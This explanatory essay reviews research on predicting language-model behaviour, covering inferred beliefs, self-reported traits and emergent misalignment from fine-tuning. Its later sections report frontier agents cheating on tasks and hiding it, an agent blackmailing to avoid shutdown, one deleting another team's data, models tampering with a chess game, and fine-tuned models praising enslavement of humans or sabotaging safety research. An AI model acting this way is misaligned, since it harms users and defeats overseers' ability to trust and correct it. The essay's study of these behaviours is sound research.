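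Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Concordance was much lower for less capable models, whose choices still rose with the inferred belief, but weakly and noisily.

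The predictions barely changed with the addition of a second hidden number, which might have captured something else about the model, such as a general tendency to say yes. Replacing the formula with a more flexible curve also made almost no difference.

A harder test was whether the predictions would work for instructions and subjects the observer had never seen. For this, the researchers used one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ for all the decisions and put the instructed threshold $\tau_j$ into the formula:

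$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

Here the decision depends only on how far the belief is above or below the threshold. This let the researchers fit the formula to, for example, thresholds and costs in kidney disease and social science, and use it to predict bets about werewolves. AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models even when both the framing and the subject were new, but accuracy for weaker models dropped well below its level on familiar decisions. So the concept of belief seems to fit stronger models better.

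The predictions are less impressive if a model's degree of belief depends mostly on the case rather than on the particular model. Any competent model should rate an elderly patient with diabetes as more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy young one, so one good model's answers might predict another's quite well. The figure of 60% to 90% of variation explained is measured against always predicting the average answer, which is an easy baseline to beat. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, most of the benefit remained. Swapping degrees of belief between models would show how much of the predictive success comes from knowing the particular model.

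The predictions in this test came from a statistical model fitted to hundreds of cases and thousands of answers, not from people. The result shows how well the concept of belief can predict behavior when it is applied consistently. A user who attributes beliefs to a chatbot after a few messages may do far worse. One finding suggests that people could use a simpler method. For the best models, the answer to "how likely is it?" alone improved on guessing by over 90% as much as all the other answers combined. A user could therefore ask a strong model for a probability and expect it to act when that probability is above the threshold in its instructions.

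### Contradictory answers

Earlier studies found language models too inconsistent to have beliefs in any useful sense. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models' stated confidence does not align with their actions. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance and then decline a bet on it that pays two to one. Other researchers found framing effects, in which two descriptions of the same problem lead to different choices.

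Models' probabilities can also contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In an unusually bad case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who could bet at these odds would profit whatever happened by buying the two separate bets and selling the combined one, because the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps the difference in price. With a third of a dollar on each bet, the profit is 1.1 cents. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

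The largest guaranteed profit per dollar is also the smallest limit on how much each probability may change that still lets one make them all consistent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the average was 0.2 cents, so changing each probability by at most about 0.2 percentage points would typically make them consistent. For Mistral Small 3.2 it was 20 cents, which means changes of up to 20 points. Models with more consistent probabilities also tended to forecast more accurately.

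Remarks unrelated to the stock, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities less consistent. But the inconsistency almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 ranges in one prompt. Similarly, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations often broke the rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly consistent within one conversation.

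Smolin and Wilder reply that people contradict themselves in all these ways, and folk psychology still works on them. An answer can be a noisy or distorted expression of a belief. Prediction depends on whether the answers still reflect a common number. A contradiction of a few percentage points changes a decision only when the belief is close to the threshold, but a gap of 20 points would spoil many predictions.

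They also tested directly for framing effects by comparing the threshold in the instructions with the belief at which a model began to say yes more often than no. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they show, the two were close in all three framings. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. In the invented example above, the model starts recommending screening at a belief of about 27% and accepting the bet at about 38%. An observer who had learned the model's usual thresholds could still predict its decisions from its beliefs, but would make mistakes by assuming that it followed instructions exactly.

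Two studies seem to disagree, possibly because they judged models by different standards. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models with useful confidence estimates kept answering questions even when heavy penalties for errors made it better to abstain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted or declined contracts roughly as a rational agent would, given their own stated chances of success. The first study compared models with the best policy for the stated penalties. The second allowed each model its own threshold and attitude to risk, so a model that answers far too readily could pass this test despite failing the first.

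### What a stated probability leaves out

If a model's stated probability sums up everything it has inferred about a patient, its decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four models and four kinds of medical diagnosis. They collected probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, then checked whether the decision helped predict the true diagnosis when they already knew the probability.

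Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the prediction error for every model on every task, so the decisions used some information that the stated probabilities left out. The amount was usually small. The error fell by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Decisions also generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, Llama on the task about children with fever.

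Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one, which supports the view that beliefs can break the rules of probability and still guide action. Passing all their tests would show only that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent who holds the belief it reports. It would not prove that the model holds that belief, because a sufficiently skilled deceiver could also pass.

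### The missing desires

A belief predicts an action only together with a desire. In 12 of Smolin and Wilder's 13 decisions, the prompt supplied the desire by stating a threshold, a payoff or a cost. For the thirteenth, the plain decision, they estimated from earlier cases how strong a belief the model needed before it acted. Their test is therefore much better evidence about beliefs than about desires.

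Users often have neither advantage. In He and colleagues' dictator games, people knew exactly what choice GPT-4o faced but misjudged how generous it would be. Telling a model what to want may not fully solve the problem. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that inferred models' preferences from their stated beliefs and decisions, and found that they tended to act on their own preferences instead of adopting the user's.

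### Whose beliefs they are

When a forecaster attributes a belief to "Claude" or "ChatGPT", it isn't obvious what has the belief. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates. One is the model's weights, but the same weights produce very different behavior in different conversations. Another is the hardware, but a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip handles many users at once. A better candidate is what they call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

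If the provider switches to a different model in the middle of a conversation, the philosopher David Chalmers would still count one individual, which he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin would count two, because the new model receives the text but none of the old model's internal states. Those states can include plans for text not yet written. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that it had internally represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line. If a different model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it might choose another rhyme. Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation, so the character can survive the switch if the new model continues it faithfully.

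These views matter for forecasting because they differ on which past answers are relevant. Smolin and Wilder's method could test the case of a switch by inferring a belief from answers before the switch and checking whether it predicts the answers after it. They ran a related experiment on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per area, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the fact was, without having to give a number. The researchers then had the model continue each piece five times, asking for a probability each time.

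Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. Differences in the reasoning a model had written typically accounted for about half of the variation in its probabilities for a single case. In a further experiment, answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict answers given after another, but answers from the same reasoning were usually better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin. Some of a model's beliefs thus seem to come from training and hold across conversations, while others form as it reasons. A user who asks a chatbot for its view and then predicts what it will do in a new chat can rely only on the beliefs that hold across conversations.

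How well beliefs and desires predict a model's behavior can also depend on the character it is playing. Beckmann and Butlin describe research on an internal signal that tracks how much a model favors a task. The signal for writing a phishing email was weak when the model played its usual assistant character but strong when it played an "evil" one. A signal for whether a statement is true also changed with the character. If a prompt suddenly pushes a model into another character, the beliefs and desires that had predicted its behavior may stop doing so.

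Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions, with no later moves to plan for. Long interactions may be harder to predict. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models changed their beliefs during games with how Bayes' rule would have changed them. The match was fairly good at first and got worse as play went on. For beliefs measured inside the models, it had fallen to less than half its initial level by the tenth round of simple games, and by the third turn of more complex ones, such as a version of poker. Predictions that assume a model has drawn the right conclusions from everything so far will probably become less accurate the longer a game lasts.

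## Whether a model's stated traits predict its conduct

Asking a model what it is like is much easier than working out its beliefs from its answers, which takes many questions. If the model says it is cautious, a user may let it manage their files. The user is then assuming that the model has a stable tendency to act cautiously and that its description of itself reflects that tendency. Either assumption could be wrong on its own. A model might act cautiously everywhere but describe itself as bold, or it might describe itself the same way every time but act differently in each situation.

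### How well people's self-descriptions predict what they do

Psychologists often measure personality by asking people how well statements like "I see myself as someone who is cautious" describe them. The most widely used questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which people's scores on these traits predicted mortality, divorce and occupational success.

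People's stated traits poorly predict what they will do on a particular occasion. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between a trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds 0.20 in people. *Your LLM, Your Style* cites research that found correlations between 0 and 0.20 even when the questionnaire and the task were supposed to measure the same thing, such as self-control. People's stated intentions to do one specific thing predict behavior better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

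To see what these numbers mean for a forecaster, imagine two randomly chosen people, one of whom describes herself as more cautious than the other does. If both caution scores and cautious behavior follow bell curves with correlation $r$, the chance that she also acts more cautiously is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to 56% accuracy and one of 0.47 to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a language model's self-description that predicts a single decision only slightly better than chance does about as well as a person's.

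### Personality questionnaires

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then measured their behavior on tasks adapted from psychology. To test risk-taking, the models chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where some cards earned points and others lost them. For social bias, they paired names typical of different groups with good or bad words. For honesty, they stated their confidence in factual answers twice, and for sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma before and after reading that the user disagreed.

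Studies of people suggest how traits should relate to these tasks. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, which is about chance. Larger models did somewhat better. The direction matched the human one for 64% of links in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

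This is weaker evidence against self-descriptions than it may seem. A model that describes itself as outgoing and then plays a card game carefully departs from a pattern seen in people, but it doesn't contradict itself. The researchers also tested whether self-descriptions and behavior were correlated within each model, by varying its temperature and system prompt. A model that always described itself as careful and always acted carefully would show no correlation in such a test, because neither would vary. Self-descriptions did vary little, with Big Five scores fluctuating 40% less in models with post-training than in models with only pretraining.

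In a further experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers told the models to take on an agreeable personality. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently, even though agreeable people tend to go along with others more.

### Asking about one behavior at a time

Kocielnik and colleagues, mostly the same team, then tried more specific questions on 11 models. The models rated statements about the card game itself, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully", instead of how cautious they were in general. Some versions of the questionnaire asked about avoiding losses and others about seeking gains, and the other tasks had similar pairs. Half the time, the models did the task in the same conversation, where they could still read their answers, and half the time in a new one.

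| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The first three tasks averaged 0.40 within one conversation, similar to the figure for people's intentions. Big Five scores reached at most 0.07 on the same tasks.

For sycophancy, the link disappeared in separate conversations. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but their sycophancy in one setting was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. The questionnaire had apparently changed their behavior, since models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just rated. If a user asks a chatbot whether it will be frank and then finds it frank, the question may have made it so, and only for that conversation.

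On social bias, models gave more stereotyped answers when they had stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes. The researchers expected this reversal because it can also occur in people who try hard to suppress a bias. Someone who believed the models' stated intentions would be wrong more often than right about their answers, though knowing about the reversal would make good forecasts possible.

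The correlation also varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's was 0.75 in the same conversation and 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. None of the other nine models showed a reliable positive correlation in separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

### A questionnaire written for language models

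Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that describes itself as more cautious actually is. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 questions about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times, and Contreras identified five traits from the answers. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

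| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Model ratings and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |

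Guardedness is the trait here closest to caution. People and models largely agreed about which models were guarded, so the difference was visible in the replies, but the models' self-descriptions did not reflect it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation between self-described and rated guardedness was −0.14, so someone who used self-descriptions to pick the more guarded of two models would be right about 46% of the time.

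With only 25 models, these correlations are imprecise. The one for guardedness could plausibly be anywhere from −0.49 to 0.16, so a weak positive link is possible. The average over the five traits, 0.09, is within the range of 0 to 0.20 found in people. But the human figures come from behavioral tasks, while Contreras usually had dozens of ratings of each model's replies, which should have made a real link easier to detect.

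Using a second model to check the first one's self-description could make the description seem more accurate than it is. On responsiveness, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap even though its test scenarios were built directly from the questionnaire's statements. Across 25 models and four traits, self-descriptions often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in the scenarios.

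### Stable tendencies

Models can have stable tendencies even if they describe them badly. In Kocielnik and colleagues' tests, social bias was almost identical across conversations (correlation 0.98). *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. All 20 had similar preferences. A forecaster could therefore learn something about which tasks a new model would choose from other models' choices, without asking any of them what they like.

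Instructions can also produce consistent behavior. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave different values to agents that use websites to do things like book flights. Agents with the same value acted alike, and differently from agents with other values. This seems to conflict with the finding that an agreeable personality barely affected sycophancy. The results may differ because a value can be enough to choose a flight, while "be agreeable" doesn't settle a moral dilemma. Some agents still mentioned their value and then did something unrelated to it. For instance, one agent instructed to follow universalism clicked on discounts.

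### Describing a situation and acting in it

Most of these tests still consist of short texts and short answers. Many safety tests similarly describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model does. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and returns the results. The paper describes four differences between answering such questions and acting as an agent.

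The first difference between describing a situation to a model and placing the model in it is the input. Suppose testers tell a model that it works inside an AI company, that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent actually in that position might receive chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email announcing a new model. Nothing would indicate that the email concerns the agent itself or that copying is possible. The testers' description picks out the relevant facts, which the agent would have to notice for itself, and draws attention to the moral question.

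An agent also has more possible actions than a model answering a questionnaire, which typically offers a few options. The agent combines many small steps, each of which may look harmless. It gets feedback after each step and can change course, so a problem may only show up late in a task. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model processes information by prompting it to plan, storing memories and splitting a goal into smaller tasks.

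These differences make it risky to generalize, but the answers may still be informative. A personality questionnaire differs from daily life in several of the same ways, and people's scores still predict some of what they do. Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns what models can do rather than what they tend to do. In one study, a scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that a model can do more as an agent, which could make a bad tendency more dangerous without changing it.

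Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's best evidence compares the same models in chat and as agents. In two studies, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another, standard post-training made a badly behaved model act well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Someone who predicted the agents' conduct from the chats would have been wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite agents that used blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid a shutdown, but this supports their argument only if the same models would have said, when asked, that they wouldn't do so.

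Whether a model's stated traits predict its conduct is still an open question, and the evidence so far is preliminary. To settle it, researchers could give the same models many situations, both as descriptions and as live tasks, and measure how well the models' answers predict their actions. Watching an agent should give better evidence than asking a model, but an agent's conduct can also change with the scaffold, as it did in Parikh's tests of coding agents.

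A model can also say one thing and do another within a single task. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Someone who had read only the concerns would probably have expected the model not to take those actions.

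### From one model to another

Predicting a model's conduct from what other models did, instead of from its self-descriptions, may work for preferences that models share, but it fails for cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes fooling the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

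Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Someone who had watched only Gemini 3.8 Flash and expected Gemini 4 Neon to cheat as often would have been off by about 55 percentage points.

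The developer's name is still somewhat informative, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But models from the same developer can behave differently. Palisade Research, which studies risky behavior in AI, had models play chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of runs, while the company's earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%.

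One of the Palisade researchers later wrote that they had expected models to tamper with the game if that was the only way to win, but had been unable to predict which models would. The first prediction requires only the intentional stance, because a player who wants to win and can't do so fairly has a reason to cheat. But every model in the experiment had that reason, so the researcher could not use it to predict how o3 would differ from o1-preview.

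Even a rate measured on the right model may not apply in a new situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated as well. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' work, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A forecaster who had tested a model only on its own could therefore call it honest and badly underestimate how often it would cheat in a team.

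## Predicting how training will change a model

The forecasts described so far were about finished models. Developers also want to know how further training will change a model, ideally before they pay for it. Companies that adapt a model to their own work face the same problem on a smaller scale. They often use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a fairly small set of new examples. Experience with people suggests that narrow lessons have narrow effects. For example, learning to pick locks doesn't usually change an apprentice's political views.

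### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning can have very broad effects on a language model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no mention of the flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy.

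After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected. But it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, writing that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They tested the models on eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model classified 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, meaning harmful to people, and none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after the same training was about 50%.

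Models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests helped users do harm but did not show the same broad misbehavior. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

The team found the effect by accident. Betley, quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, explains that they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behavior they have learned. When the team asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores. This prompted the team to check, and they found that the scores were accurate, though models' self-descriptions are often a poor guide to their behavior.

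### How broad the effect is

The 20% figure depends on the model and the questions. In the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee pointed out that on 48 other, preregistered questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 gave such answers much more often. They also said the exact rate mattered less than showing that the effect exists, though forecasters need the rate.

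Other training data produced stronger effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work.

How much a fine-tuned model misbehaves also depends on the format of the question. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it write lists of numbers, which included numbers with bad associations such as 666. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these lists. The resulting misbehavior was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code. Someone who tested such a model only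 in ordinary conversation could badly underestimate its misalignment.

In studies of more realistic training, the effect has spread to different degrees. Owain Evans, who supervised the original work, describes an Anthropic experiment in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Researchers put a Claude model through the company's standard coding training but let it cheat on some tasks. The model learned to cheat and went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, even trying to sabotage safety research. However, in their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which learning to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

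Fine-tuning may also weaken good behavior even when the training data contains no bad examples. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites a 2023 paper in which training on ordinary instructions reduced alignment, though its measures were very different. This can't explain the insecure-code result, because models trained on secure code did not change in the same way. Still, a forecaster should compare harmful training with harmless training as well as with no training.

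### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. They rated how surprising each outcome would be in a long list of possible experiments and outcomes that included the real ones. According to Evans's announcement, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

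Evans described the survey to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey" and said that people had not expected the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* makes it sound more formal, calling it a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. These descriptions don't give the number of respondents or their ratings, so readers can't tell how strongly the respondents agreed or how much another group's answers might differ.

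Even with those numbers, the survey would be hard to score as a forecast, because respondents rated surprise rather than probability. If an experiment has twenty possible outcomes, a sensible person may find each of them surprising, even though one will happen. The team would have to compare the ratings of real and false outcomes to find out whether respondents could tell them apart. The survey is also weak evidence about folk psychology, because the respondents were researchers and the descriptions don't include how they reached their judgments. They may have thought about the model as a character, about the mathematics of training, or about earlier experiments.

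The survey is better evidence against the claim that the result was obvious, which some people on social media made after the announcement. One referee found the jump from insecure code to hostility toward humans very surprising, but another thought it unsurprising because earlier work had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues answered that refusing harmful requests is different from giving harmful answers to innocent ones. In the supplementary information to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behavior. The survey gives them at least some support, because the researchers they asked did not find the result obvious in advance.

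### What sort of character would answer this way?

A year after the discovery, Marks and colleagues proposed a rule that would have suggested roughly the right prediction. In their account, the persona selection model, the assistant is a character learned in pretraining. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character.

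In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues think is somewhat too strong, training works like Bayes' rule. Before training, the language model gives each possible character $c$ some probability. An example with request $x$ and reply $y$ then raises the probability of characters who would be likely to reply that way:

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

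The numbers in this table are invented. They show what happens when the assistant gives a user insecure code that the user did not ask for.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing the flaw | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 97% | 2% | 62% | Under 1% |
| Careless | 2% | 30% | 19% | 20% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 19% | 80% |

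A malicious character starts out as a very unlikely explanation for the replies but soon becomes the best one. Such a character would also give dangerous advice about medicine or marriage, so the forecaster should expect bad behavior outside coding.

Suppose the user asks for the insecure code. All three characters might then supply it 90% of the time, so the example would not favor any of them and the probabilities would stay at 97%, 2% and 1%. This matches the experiment in which the user wanted the code for a class. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for actual bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

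Researchers now use a technique called inoculation prompting when they have to train a model on examples of unwanted behavior. They rewrite the requests to ask for that behavior, which can keep the model from misbehaving more broadly even though the replies in the training data stay essentially the same. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the misalignment mostly goes away when the user asks for the insecure code, but that some can remain under certain conditions.

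The rule also fits a case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Someone who uses such names might well live in the nineteenth century, and would then also have old-fashioned beliefs about geography. In a third case, the training described the character directly. Researchers trained a model on many sentences stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

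But a model could learn to write insecure code and stay helpful in every other way. Evans suggests that such a character would be very odd and rare in pretraining text, so the model settles more easily on a generally bad character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports related evidence that models can learn the narrow behavior alone, but that the broad version is measurably more stable and more efficient. This helps explain the effect, but it doesn't yet let a forecaster predict how often a particular model will misbehave.

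### Choosing the right character

The rule's predictions depend on which character the forecaster imagines. Someone who pictured a careless programmer would have predicted sloppy answers on other topics, but not praise for Hitler. One commentator quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment* would have expected a general loss of ability and perhaps offers to hack things, also reasonable guesses about someone who writes insecure code. The archaic bird names could come from a modern collector of old bird books, who would know that there are 50 states.

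The same difficulty arises when a model is trained to comply with harmful requests. A person who willingly helps strangers build bombs is probably not a good person, so the rule seems to predict that this training will make a model broadly malicious. The models that Betley and colleagues trained this way did not show the broad misbehavior of the insecure-code models. But Evans describes models at Anthropic that were trained, for internal testing, to answer every request and that unintentionally became somewhat misaligned. A supporter of the rule could explain the first result by picturing an obedient character and the second by picturing a malicious one. Since the same training could suggest either character, the rule can't be used to predict which result will occur.

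It is also a poor guide to how much training will change a model. Taken literally, the calculation in the table implies that the model almost certainly has a malicious character after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time on the selected questions. A malicious character could often behave well, but Evans describes the trained model as a mixture in which either the old helpful character or one of various bad ones may answer. Most people would already consider a programmer malicious for sabotaging half of all requests, yet researchers at OpenAI found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code before broad misalignment appeared. For bad medical advice, the threshold was 25%.

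A referee suggested that the result could be explained without characters. Words about education in the request may simply be a strong cue that preserves the model's ordinary behavior, without the model inferring anything about anyone's intentions. Betley and colleagues replied by citing OpenAI researchers, who had found an internal feature in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful training and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Misbehavior became more common when the researchers strengthened this feature and rarer when they weakened it. This supports the idea that training drew on something the model had learned from text about bad people, but it does not show that a person could have picked the right character beforehand.

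### Behavior that fits no character

Marks and colleagues list several kinds of behavior that seem to count against their view. Models that are good at mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and reversed its answer. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, although no ordinary person would find them persuasive.

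Their explanation is that the language model tries to write a human-like assistant but doesn't always succeed. If a character in a novel states that water boils at 50°C, the mistake may be the author's rather than the character's. Similarly, a language model that doesn't know how many times a letter occurs in a word can't write an assistant who does. For 3 + 5, they suggest that the language model has two conflicting ideas of the assistant, one who answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions and one who knows arithmetic.

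This is plausible, but it makes the view less useful for forecasting. If human-like behavior counts as the character and everything else counts as a flaw in the writing, very little could prove the view wrong. However, Marks and colleagues claim only that the assistant's intentions will be human-like, not its abilities. A forecaster might therefore use the assistant's character to predict that a model will try to answer a question honestly, but would need other evidence to predict whether it will answer correctly.

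A deeper objection is that a model trained to predict people doesn't have to resemble them. An actor playing Hamlet has to know what Hamlet would do but doesn't have to share his aims, and could change the performance to suit the actor's own. Training can also create goal-directed behavior without any human example to copy. Networks that started from random settings and learned only by playing reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. If post-training gives a language model aims that don't come from imitating people, a forecaster who perfectly understood the assistant character could still mispredict the model's behavior.

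Marks and colleagues expect training mostly to reuse the characters learned in pretraining, because this is an easy way to produce the conversations that developers reward. But they expect much larger amounts of post-training to create more chances for something new to develop. Their impression is that their view's predictions did not get worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no count of successful and failed predictions.

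One of their experiments shows why the matter is hard to settle. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to toss a coin. Heads meant the assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would get a request to help poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances across many versions of the test. Anyone who knew the assistant's preferences could have guessed the direction of this result. But the model was writing as the user, so the preferences had either spread beyond the assistant character or belonged to something else.

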